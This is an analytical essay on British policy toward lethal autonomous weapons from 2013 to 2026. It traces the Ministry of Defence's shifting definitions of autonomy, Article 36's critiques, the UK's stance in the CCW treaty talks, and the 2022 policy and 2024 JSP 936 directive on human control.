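The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took up the complaint about the definition in April 2018, after taking evidence on AI in general from more than 200 witnesses over ten months. It called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree within eight months on a definition the same as or similar to "that used by the rest of the world". Army Technology reported the committee's warning that Britain could otherwise be "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

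Article 36 welcomed the report in *Lords AI committee*, a response published that week. It warned that Britain might adopt weapons that chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control but did not meet the British definition of autonomy. The committee's phrase "the rest of the world" was imprecise, because states had not agreed a definition. But the American and Red Cross definitions were similar, and the British one differed greatly from both.

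The ministry refused to change its definition. Article 36, citing a written answer of 23 April, noted that the defence minister Mark Lancaster, whom MPs had pressed several times on the subject, had officially rejected the idea. In June the government told the committee that it had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system". The previous November, a minister had said the task was to get an internationally agreed definition through the CCW. The United Nations Association – UK thought these positions incoherent at best. They are compatible, since a government can keep its own definition until one is agreed internationally, but starting with a definition so far from everyone else's was a poor way to reach agreement.

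The Ministry of Defence had explained its thinking in May 2018, between the minister's answer and the formal reply, in *Human-machine teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18). Annex A says there is no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, because people use the words differently in different settings. In technical conversation, a machine is autonomous if it can work for a long time with little oversight, and even a landmine sometimes qualifies. In legal and ethical debate, the word often implies agency and independent decision-making, which arguably only sentient beings have. By that standard, the ministry wrote, no machine would be autonomous in the foreseeable future. It thought it "often more useful" to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, considering how much of a particular task a machine can do by itself and how much direct human control to keep.

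Elsewhere in the note, the UK Ministry of Defence used driverless cars to show how definitions can go wrong. Nevada legislators had defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted AI for human decision-making. The law unintentionally covered modern cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes, and the state swiftly repealed it. The ministry concluded that governments should be wary of creating legal obligations for technology that does not yet exist. The example is a good argument against heavily restricting everything in a broad category, but a weaker one for adopting a narrow category, because the ICRC avoids Nevada's mistake by using a broad definition and proposing to ban only some of the weapons it covers.

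Article 36 responded to the concept note in July with *Shifting definitions*. The paper acknowledged that the ministry had neither rejected nor replaced its definition, but called the annex a "subtle but significant" response to pressure from parliamentarians. If autonomy was a matter of degree, officials could discuss how to balance software and human control in each function of a weapon. The evidence for a shift was weak, because the annex repeated the promise about LAWS, the note's glossary reprinted the old definition, and the government's June refusal came after both. But Article 36's reading gained some support in August, when the UK submitted a paper in Geneva seeking agreement on the elements of human control.

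Article 36 had also changed its emphasis. In April it had welcomed the demand for a new definition within eight months. In July it said it was "probably prudent for the UK not to rush", because states were still divided over definitions but increasingly agreed that human control should be the focus. Article 36 argued that it would be more productive for the UK to explain what control people must keep when they identify targets and decide to apply force at a particular place and time. It wanted military and civilian specialists to work on this together, and the departments responsible for civilian AI to take part.

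This was sensible advice, and close to what Article 36 had asked for in 2013. A new definition would have moved Phalanx, HAROP and the sentry gun into the autonomous category without settling how anyone was allowed to use them. Lubell later made a similar case to the Lords. He said that many definitions would include missiles in use since the 1980s, and that he preferred principles that apply to a system whatever its label.

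### Whether the definition was an evasion

Article 36 was right that the promise not to develop LAWS ruled out almost nothing, but that promise was only one part of British policy. Weapons that the UK Ministry of Defence classed as automated still came under its separate promise of human control, which it repeated in 2017 as "an absolute guarantee of human oversight". International humanitarian law also applies to a weapon whatever its owner calls it. The ministry also concluded from its rule about supervising long missions in complex settings that an armed system will need a two-way data link to its controllers, though perhaps not a continuous one. That requirement would constrain real machines however "autonomous" is defined.

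The promise of human control was loose. In 2017, as in 2013, the government offered the reassurance that a person sets the parameters of automatic modes. A loitering munition could therefore fall outside the LAWS promise because it follows rules, and meet the human control promise because a person chose its settings. The need for supervision might still rule it out, but the ministry did not say how long or complex a mission had to be before supervision was needed.

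None of this shows why the ministry chose its definition. The definition dates from 2011, two years before Lord Astor's promise and three years before the Geneva talks, so the ministry could hardly have designed it to weaken either. Its decision to keep the definition in 2017 and 2018 is better evidence of its motives, because by then it knew about both the criticism and the link to policy. It may have wanted freedom to develop new weapons, but it may equally have believed that agency is what matters morally, or seen no reason to change terms that it thought had become "widely accepted and used".

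Article 36 mostly discussed the definition's effects, not the government's motives. It came closer to alleging a motive in *Ensuring meaningful human control* (2016), a submission to a parliamentary committee, which said that UK policy "seeks to avoid movement towards multilateral agreement" on human control. The definition is weak evidence for that claim, but the government's open opposition to a new treaty is much stronger evidence.

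## The UK's case against a new treaty, 2013–2026

Britain opposed new law on autonomous weapons before the Geneva talks began. In May 2013 the UN Human Rights Council debated a report by Christof Heyns, its investigator of unlawful killings, who wanted every state to declare a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. According to Hansard (2013), the Labour MP Nia Griffith told the Commons on 17 June that 24 states had joined the debate and only Britain had opposed a moratorium. Alistair Burt, answering for the Foreign Office, thought she was overestimating support, since many states had given no view. He said France and the United States held similar views to Britain's.

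The government's case has changed little since then. Burt said Britain had no plans to develop such robots but would not make this a formal moratorium, because the Geneva Conventions and their protocols already provided "a sufficiently robust framework". When the Liberal Democrat MP Tessa Munt asked what would stop British companies from building the weapons for export, Burt again relied on existing law. He agreed with Griffith, however, that the CCW seemed the right place for states to discuss the subject.

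### How the CCW works

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework treaty. Its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, each covering one category, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

Before a protocol on autonomous weapons could be adopted, a group of governmental experts would discuss the subject and report to a meeting of the treaty's parties. The parties would then decide whether the group may negotiate and what it should produce. If it produced a draft, they would decide whether to adopt it. The parties make all these decisions by consensus, so any state can block a proposal by formally objecting. The expert group's terms of reference also require it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (United Nations, 2025).

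Any one of the 128 parties can therefore stop a discussion from becoming a negotiation, or withhold its agreement until text is deleted. Løvold (2026) calls this a de facto veto in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, and notes that the newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so states don't need the veto to avoid unwelcome obligations. Britain ratified the 2003 protocol in November 2024, according to a working paper by the United Kingdom (2025), and was not bound by it for the 21 years before that. The veto is more useful to a government that does not want a rule to exist, perhaps because its allies would accept the rule or because the rule would make its own weapons look illegitimate.

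### The Foreign Office's three reasons

In April 2016 Article 36 and four other British groups asked the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, to support a treaty. They argued that Britain, as a major developer of military technology, had a clear interest in keeping everyone's weapons under human control. Article 36's briefing for MPs, *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on ‘lethal autonomous weapons systems’* (2015), had argued that since Britain had given up these weapons itself, it should want a law that stopped others from having them. Hammond had written in 2015 that a fully autonomous weapon able to satisfy Britain's targeting process was beyond even the technology envisaged for the future. If so, a ban on such weapons would not have taken away anything British forces could use.

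Tobias Ellwood, the minister who replied in May, gave three reasons for refusing. First, he said that humanitarian law was sufficient to assess any future weapon and regulate its use, and that a new treaty might undermine that law by giving the impression that it was insufficient. Second, he said that more autonomous technology might make weapons more precise and so spare civilians, and might also help with logistics and disaster relief, which a loosely worded ban could obstruct. Third, he said it was too soon to ban "something we simply cannot define", since delegates in Geneva still disagreed about whether a ban would cover highly automated systems already in use.

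The UK's point about precision is a reason to draft a treaty narrowly. It counts against banning every weapon with a sensor, but Article 36 has never called for a ban on missile defences, and a weapons treaty need not mention disaster relief. Defining the weapons was a real problem in 2016, partly because of the government's own unusual definition. The problem is less serious now because the expert group agreed on a characterisation of the weapons by consensus in September 2026.

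Ellwood also rejected "meaningful human control", saying that what is meaningful is "an almost entirely subjective judgment". British officials had been more receptive a year earlier at a meeting in Parliament. According to Article 36's *Roundtable on UK position on autonomous weapons systems* (2015), everyone there broadly agreed that meaningful human control was needed and on roughly what it involved. When the officials asked for a definition, others replied that endorsing the principle might be more productive at that stage than defining it. This answer was awkward because Article 36 had spent two years asking the government what "human control" meant.

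Still, subjectivity alone is not enough reason to reject a standard. The law that Ellwood called adequate forbids "excessive" civilian harm, and commanders have to judge what is excessive without a formula. The British standard since 2022, "context-appropriate human involvement", is no more exact.

Ellwood's reply was firmer on one point than anything ministers had said in 2013. Burt had said there were no plans "at present", while Ellwood described a commitment "to never seek to develop fully autonomous weapons systems". However, he meant weapons that could operate "without any human control", which was as vague as the 2013 promise.

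### Weapon reviews

The claim that existing law is sufficient depends on somebody applying it to new weapons, and Ellwood called weapon reviews "the correct vehicle". Serving military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out Britain's reviews, according to the ministry's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), which explains how Britain meets its duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

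The organisation Article 36 gave delegates in Geneva a briefing that April on why reviews were not enough. Its main objection was that only states thinking of acquiring autonomous weapons would review them. They would not have to tell anyone that a review was under way, and other states would have no formal way to object. Article 36 thought it "deeply unacceptable" to leave a change in the nature of warfare to the governments that wanted to make it.

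Fewer than thirty states were known to have a weapons review procedure, and no international body checked the results or set a common standard. Article 36 added that there was little evidence that reviews had ever prevented a state from adopting a problematic weapon. If states keep their reviews secret, though, outsiders would see few refusals even if lawyers regularly rejected weapons. The secrecy also leaves the government unable to show that the reviews work.

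Article 36 had a stronger argument about what reviewers are asked to do. They examine one weapon at a time, often as a narrow legal check after the decision to buy it. Autonomy may arrive through a series of small changes, each of which looks acceptable compared with the last, so that earlier approvals become precedents for later ones. If states have not agreed how much control a person must have, lawyers in London and Moscow can both review the same weapon conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions.

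The International Committee of the Red Cross had likewise told states that they could not leave these questions solely to national reviews. Article 36 still wanted the CCW to discuss reviews for all weapons, and suggested borrowing from the regulation of medicines and pesticides, where new evidence of harm can trigger a fresh assessment. States would also need reviews under a treaty, to check new weapons against its rules. Ellwood's preference for better compliance was therefore compatible with a treaty, and the disagreement was over whether the law that reviewers apply has gaps.

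### The gaps in existing law

In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at Article 36, pointed out the main gap in humanitarian law, which gives no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how large an area it may cover. This hardly matters with a rifle, but an autonomous weapon can extend both the duration and the area of an attack.

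A government lawyer could answer that existing law implies this limit. Commanders must judge the likely harm to civilians before they attack, so they may not launch a weapon that will roam for so long that they can't make that judgement. I think this is a good reading of the law, but nothing obliges other states to share it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate says that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves.

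The other gap Minor identified was ethical. She argued that a weapon that identifies people by sensor and kills them treats them as objects, however accurate it is, and that humanitarian law does not address this. The European Union has begun to protect people from harmful automated decisions in civilian life, and she thought the case for protection was stronger when the decision was to kill. A government that considers humanitarian law complete has to say either that treating people this way is not wrong or that law should not deal with it, but Ellwood took neither position in his letter.

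### The March 2020 paper

By 2020 British officials had said a lot in Geneva about how people control weapons, and Article 36 approved of most of it. Article 36's fullest assessment is Moyes (2020), *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response?* The phrase “pink eyed terminators” comes from Boris Johnson's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2019.

Moyes found that the British statements had "conceptual clarity" and matched Article 36's thinking on the key points. In them, the UK strongly emphasised human control and said commanders could exercise it by restricting a weapon's target profiles, where and how long it operates, and how many times it can apply force. The UK also called for systems that people can understand at a functional level, which it said depends on both the system's design and its operators' training. An operator would need to know what sets the weapon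 off, though presumably not how each line of its software works. The UK recognised that the necessary limits vary with the setting.

This was a large advance on 2013, when Burt told the Commons that setting the parameters was "the human element". The later statements identified which parameters matter, and Article 36, in its first paper, had urged the government to write down much the same limits. The two sides had come close to agreeing on the substance of control.

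Moyes criticised how British delegates presented this material. They repeatedly accompanied it with the claim that existing law was wholly sufficient and new law unnecessary. They added that states disagreed too much for new law to be possible, and that a treaty without certain military powers would be unwelcome even if it were possible. Moyes thought this made it hard for other states to take a lead from the useful content.

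Moyes also used the point about disagreement against the government. Britain might hold that a commander must set the duration and area of an attack to make a legal judgement, and that the law requires an operator to understand the system, but other states might disagree on either point. Moyes argued that such different readings of the same law are evidence that it is inadequate.

The argument shows an inconsistency, since the government cited disagreement as a reason not to negotiate while describing existing law as clear enough. It gives less support to the claim that a treaty would help. States also disagree about proportionality, and few conclude that they need a new treaty on it. States that cannot agree on what existing law requires may also fail to agree on new law, particularly if each has a veto.

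For now, Moyes asked only that Britain gather its scattered statements in one place, under the heading of the CCW's 2019 principle on human-machine interaction. Hammond had accepted in 2015 that the government needed to consolidate its statements, but a year later campaigners were reminding him that it had not done so. Moyes also noted that British officials saw possible merit in a code of conduct.

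### Keeping the military powers in the talks

Britain's best argument is that the United States, Russia, China and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a treaty without them would restrain countries like Britain while leaving its likely adversaries free. The states most inclined to sign would also be those least likely to misuse the weapons. The United Kingdom made a milder version of this argument in its 2025 paper, calling the CCW "a vital forum for states with diverse military and humanitarian objectives".

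Article 36 responded in 2016 that Britain "appears to be the only state" in the CCW talks to have explicitly ruled out new law, and that British governments had taken similar positions early in the talks on incendiary weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Minor added in 2023 that British governments had then changed course once other states took the initiative, and she called the claim that existing law is sufficient "a holding pattern".

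The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are good precedents for a new treaty. Their supporters gave up on consensus and negotiated outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. Britain joined both treaties, and in its 2025 paper it called them "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture". But, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, several European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia, a weakness that a sceptical official would predict. Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check, because inspectors can recognise a landmine but may not be able to tell whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval.

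Minor argued that a treaty would be useful even without the major powers, because other states could cite it as a standard. Without a treaty, she argued, the countries using the weapons, including adversaries that Britain worries about, would set the norms through their own practice. She preferred the UN General Assembly, where all states have a seat and a majority can decide.

### Closer on substance, 2022–2025

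Britain had meanwhile joined statements that were hard to reconcile with the view that no action was needed. In 2022 it endorsed one such joint statement at the General Assembly, along with the United States and many supporters of a treaty. According to Minor, the signatories recognised serious humanitarian, legal, security and ethical concerns, and described a combination of prohibitions and regulations as a way forward. Article 36 welcomed Britain's signature.

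In 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They cover systems that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets "with lethal force" without further action by the operator. This definition is close to the American one that Britain had declined to adopt in 2018. Minor objected only to the word "lethal", since death is a possible result of using a weapon, not a feature of its design. According to their subtitle, though, the articles set out measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". Britain was willing to specify how existing law applied to these weapons, but Minor still counted it in the minority that preferred political standards or good practices to a binding instrument.

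She was also pessimistic about the CCW, predicting that it would produce no legally or politically binding rules. Later that year its parties told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that allowed for a treaty or something much weaker. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. By September 2026, 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to the monitoring project Automated Decision Research (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

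In a November 2025 paper, the UK called the rolling text the group's best opportunity and proposed using it as the basis for "further discussions and deliberations", but did not mention negotiations.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch lists what states had agreed: a characterisation of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk reduction and accountability. Russia and China both welcomed the outcome. This is the best evidence yet for Britain's view that the CCW can get rivals to agree on something substantive. However, reaching consensus weakened the text. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

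Britain's delegate called the report "a significant milestone" and the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report, had broad support and stayed within the CCW. Its statement was compatible with either Austria's call for a mandate to negotiate or Russia's preference for keeping the group a forum for discussion. Austria warned that another round of deliberation would settle nothing.

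In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a draft protocol after 25 days of negotiation in 2027, and Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Britain was not among them, but Løvold does not list the other votes, so it may have voted in favour, abstained or been absent. Even a vote in favour would not have committed Britain to a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding.

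The Review Conference opened on 16 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quoted the head of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Article 36 helped to found, as saying that only about a dozen states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed a binding instrument. Their opposition was enough to block a mandate to negotiate one. According to a Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, although nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of one. States agreed instead to start drafting an instrument, again by consensus. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called this "a significant step forward", but Stop Killer Robots was disappointed.

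Ziegler records American opposition to the stronger mandate but not what Britain argued during the week, so the September statement is the best guide to Britain's position. The outcome closely fits that statement, because the work continues within the CCW and builds on the agreed report. It also means Britain does not yet have to choose between a treaty and voluntary guidelines. If the drafting group proposes a binding protocol, Britain and every state that opposed one in November will have to decide whether to join the consensus.

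## The 2022 defence AI policy and what followed, 2022–2026

In June 2022, while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over a treaty, the Ministry of Defence rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. The change was part of a larger plan to bring AI into the armed forces, set out in the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). The passages on weapons are in a companion policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022).

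The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons, but insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". It argued that limits set at the start risked being arbitrary and soon out of date. It wanted to treat AI like electricity in a large engineering project, where engineers first decide what the system should do, then deal with the hazards in design, manufacture and use.

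Such involvement could mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time or sets its operating parameters beforehand. Alistair Burt had told MPs in 2013 that setting the parameters was "the human element", an idea that became written policy in 2022.

The ministry justified a variable standard of human control by citing the need for speed. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that detect and fire on a threat faster than a person could react, so requiring live supervision would leave the crew unprotected. This is a good argument against requiring the same form of control for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why the ministry set no minimum or why it didn't name the parameters that people must set.

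An annex on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) applied the standard to the Geneva debate. The ministry called weapons without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable" and said their use could not satisfy humanitarian law or its own ethical principles. It also opposed systems without "meaningful" human involvement, a word that Tobias Ellwood had rejected in 2016 as almost entirely subjective.

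There are five of these principles, and they apply to office software as well as to weapons:

- **Human-centricity:** teams must assess how a system affects people, including the targets of military action.
- **Responsibility:** identifiable people must answer for what the system does, and the means of human control must be clear.
- **Understanding:** the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
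- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those in charge must look for unintended harms and reduce them.
- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Understanding matters most for control over a weapon. The ministry wrote that understanding "may" include knowing which environment suits a system and how the system might fail. An operator who knew both could predict a weapon's behaviour fairly well, but the ministry did not require either.

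### The campaigners' response

On 15 June, the day the policy came out, the UK members of Stop Killer Robots replied in a joint statement, Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. They were pleased that the government still accepted limits on what machines should do and used ethics as well as law to set them. They also welcomed the end of what they called a "sci-fi-esque" definition, which counted machines as autonomous only if they could understand "higher level command intent". They gave some of the credit to members of Parliament who had pressed ministers on the subject.

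But they thought the new phrase "could mean almost anything", and that the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us". They found no mention of limits on how long a weapon operates or over what area. They also found that the ministry had not required users to understand the target profile, including what else might match it by mistake, or said whether a machine may identify people and fire on them automatically.

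In Geneva, British officials had already described most of these limits as ways to control a weapon, so the new policy was vaguer than their statements there.

The campaigners also complained that ministers had not consulted the public. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) records that the ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months and wrote the ethical principles with a government data-ethics centre. But that work concerned the principles, and the ministry's AI ethics panel, a group of outside experts and officials who advised on them, had no part in the policy on LAWS.

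Richard Moyes of Article 36 was a member of that panel, so he was advising the ministry on AI ethics while his organisation criticised its weapons policy. The two roles were compatible, since the panel was informal and had no decision-making power, and the ministry stated openly that the panel had not worked on LAWS. But the ministry did not use the panel to test its weapons policy, even though one of the members was a leading critic of that policy.

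In September 2022 the defence minister Baroness Goldie told a peer that officials were exploring how to put the policy into practice, including "further elaboration" of the concept behind the new phrase, according to UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). She left the acceptability of particular weapons to the ministry's legal reviews.

### Twelve questions

By then, Article 36 had worked out what such an elaboration should contain. In her April 2023 evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, Minor repeated twelve questions for the government that Article 36 had drawn up in 2019. Five concern whether a kind of autonomous weapon or use is acceptable, and seven concern whether a proposed duty or limit is reasonable. She thought "context-appropriate" involvement, once spelled out, would be similar to meaningful human control.

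Most of the questions can be answered yes or no. One concerns users who know what a weapon is meant to hit but not which physical features it will treat as a target, which can happen when the target profile is built by machine learning. For example, a drone's software might learn to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs. Its operator would know that it is meant to hit tanks, but perhaps nobody would know whether it responds to the turret, the tracks or the shadow.

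If the UK called this unacceptable, it could not let such a drone fire by itself, but it could still use the software to suggest targets for a person to approve. It could also keep missile defences that rely on a known speed and radar signature. Calling it acceptable would mean relying on test results without knowing what sets the weapon off. The UK would then have to decide how much testing is enough and whether results from open country apply in a town.

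Another question is whether people should control the area in which a weapon can search for targets, so that they can meet their legal duties. If the answer were yes, a commander would have to set a boundary before each use and could not use a weapon that was unable to stay within it. The size of the area could vary, so the boundary could be wide at sea and narrow in a city. Answering no would be hard to defend, because a commander would have to judge the likely harm to civilians in places that nobody had considered. The UK could have said yes while conceding little, given what it had already said in Geneva.

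The questions about people are harder for the government. One concerns weapons that identify human targets from biometrics, and another concerns weapons that select groups by perceived race, gender or age. Moyes explained to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that whether someone is a lawful target depends on the situation and not on any physical trait, and that even carrying a gun does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Software trained to tell fighters from civilians might therefore learn to treat skin colour or age as evidence.

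Later that month the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee heard two views of the government's phrase. Taniel Yusef of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to know which contexts it covered, who decided what was appropriate and how anyone could verify it. She also thought one policy could not be expected to cover both human resources and weapons. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, was more hopeful, saying the phrase might "get some traction" if people worked through its meaning, which nobody had yet done.

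### The Lords report and the government's refusal

The committee heard 35 witnesses and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), peers agreed in principle with the aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible, but concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) noted that the peers had not found the transparency that the ministry described as central to its approach.

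The committee was surprised that Britain no longer had a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The ministry had told it that an overly narrow definition could quickly become outdated, and campaigners had made a similar criticism of the ministry's previous one. The committee proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further input from an operator.

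The ministry refused to adopt the proposed definition in February 2024, in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It said that people tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that this threatened British defence interests when Russia was at war in Ukraine. It feared that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back responsible countries while ignoring the rules themselves. It also objected that the proposed definition covered what a machine can do, regardless of the controls its owner places on it, so a gun that could fire by itself might be banned even if its owner never allowed it to.

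The last objection has some force, but it concerns how to write a ban, and a definition alone prohibits nothing. Less than a year earlier, Britain had co-sponsored draft articles in Geneva that described autonomous weapons in almost the same words. The ministry cited those articles in its reply as evidence of British leadership.

The ministry was also unusually clear about its motive, writing in its reply that it was avoiding a definition partly because one might help those who wanted a treaty.

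The government may have had another, unstated reason. It still maintained that Britain had no "fully autonomous" weapons. Under the committee's definition, that claim might have been false whenever a ship's crew switched Phalanx to automatic, depending on whether shooting down a missile counts as lethal force.

The ministry gave more detail on human control than it had in 2022. It said the context includes the system's purpose, its surroundings and the likely threats. A battle at sea or high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment". It said human involvement occurs whenever authorised and qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit a system, at any point from design to the investigation after an attack.

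This includes the programmer who chooses the training data and the official who approves the purchase. The committee had asked for control at every stage, and early decisions do affect what a weapon later does. But every weapon has human involvement of this kind, so the phrase rules out weapons only if the ministry says which decisions people must make shortly before an attack. The ministry did adopt Article 36's term "meaningful human control" to describe its aim.

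The government also responded to the complaint about consultation, saying that public consultation was "not widespread practice within Defence". When peers asked it to let the ethics panel examine autonomous weapons, it replied that the panel's terms of reference already allowed this.

### The 2024 directive

The ministry provided the promised detail in JSP 936, a set of internal rules. Officials had issued it within the ministry by May 2024, according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and published the first part that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

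The directive binds everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI systems within its scope. Each major branch must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must rate the ethical risk of what they build. The most serious cases go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that helps apply physical force gets special attention, and staff must halt a system whose ethical risks become unacceptable. But the ministry described much of this as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

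In a cover note, the ministry said it would not list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It accepted that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thought it "much more likely" that careful design could make a given idea acceptable.

The ministry's approach is a reasonable answer to many worries about AI. A target recogniser that makes too many mistakes, for example, may improve with better data. But Article 36 objects to machines that kill people on the basis of sensor data, however well they work, so better engineering cannot meet its objection. The ministry's approach provides no way to rule such weapons out in advance, though the ministry did not say that they were acceptable.

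JSP 936 also applies only to systems that include AI. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with Stop Killer Robots, had warned the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee against confusing AI with autonomy. She gave the example of Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that she said does not really use AI. A weapon like that would still need a legal review, but the directive might not cover it.

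Compared with the twelve questions, the 2022 policy, the 2024 response and the directive leave this position:

| Article 36's question | Answered? | The ministry's position |
|---|---|---|
| May a weapon identify people as targets from biometrics? | No | It declines to list acceptable systems |
| May it target groups by perceived race, gender or age? | Partly | Teams must prevent unfair discrimination, but there is no ban on such profiles |
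| May its target profile change after activation without a person certifying the change? | Partly | Systems may learn in use if controls exist; no rule on new targets |
| May users not know which physical features trigger it? | In effect, yes | Testing can make up for decisions that nobody can explain |
| May users not know what else it might hit? | Partly | Operators must understand a system's limitations |
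| Are users fully responsible for checking the risk to civilians? | Partly | Responsibility for a system's behaviour does not rest on the operator alone |
| Should users avoid places where civilian and military objects that trigger it are mixed? | Partly | Cities may call for less autonomy than the sea |
| Should people control the area it searches? | Partly | Teams must limit its behaviour, but may choose another kind of limit |
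| Should people control how long it searches? | Partly | The same applies to limits on time |
| Should legal judgement come close in time to the attack? | No | No rule on the interval |
| Should users set how many times it can apply force? | No | No rule on the number |
| Must users understand the effects of the weapon? | Partly | Training covers behaviour and limitations, not the type of force |

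The Ministry of Defence wrote that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a machine learning system reached an individual decision, and that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". It was writing about AI in general, but it made no exception for weapons. It relies on testing to show the overall risk. Testing a tank-hunting drone might give a commander a reliable error rate without revealing which civilian vehicles the software is likely to mistake for a tank.

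The ministry told teams to consider and reduce the harms of "intentional" bias, which could sound like permission for profiles based on race, gender or age. It may have meant something harmless, since elsewhere it suggests giving rare objects extra weight in training data so that software learns to recognise them.

The answers on area and duration would be fuller if they included British statements in Geneva, and the 2024 response referred readers to two of those papers. But an officer applying JSP 936 learns only that limits "may be geospatial, temporal, or functional", whereas Article 36 wanted limits on both area and time.

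### The promise that outlived its definition

The campaigners were right that the old definition had gone from the weapons policy, but the ministry kept the promise built on it. In the same annex, it repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". An undated parliamentary answer, from September 2022 at the latest, called this position "clear and unchanged", according to UK Parliament. The defence minister James Cartlidge gave MPs the same assurance in 2023, Forces News reported.

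For a time, ministers were promising not to build fully autonomous weapons but no longer defined the term. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government gave a new definition of them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

The new version improves in one respect on the old promise, which covered only machines that nobody could build, because it could apply to a drone on sale today. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government has broken it, because the ministry decides what involvement is appropriate. The undated answer also ruled out only "fully" autonomous weapons, and went on to describe what Britain would do "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

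In November 2024 the ministry brought back part of its 2011 definition of autonomous systems in JSP 936. Under the new version, a machine only has to act on high-level goals, not understand a commander's intent. The definition also matters less than it used to, because the directive applies to AI at every level of autonomy.

### From "automation, not autonomy" to a £5 billion programme

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 departed from the ministry's 2017 position that it wanted "increasing automation, not autonomy". Summarising the review in January 2026, the defence minister Al Carns said Britain must move towards "a greater use of autonomy and AI" to improve the armed forces' "capability and lethality" (UK Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). In July the ministry told MPs that the review made this an immediate priority, citing lessons from Ukraine, and that the government would invest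 more than £5 billion in autonomous systems over four years (UK Parliament, 2026).

That sum covers autonomous systems in general, so it does not show how much will be spent on weapons that find their own targets. The UK Ministry of Defence has also reported on how its senior officers for responsible AI are applying the directive, and says it emphasises good governance as it carries out the review. Officers who buy and use the new systems can learn from JSP 936 who has to approve them, but not whether a weapon may target people or how long after a commander's decision it may still attack.
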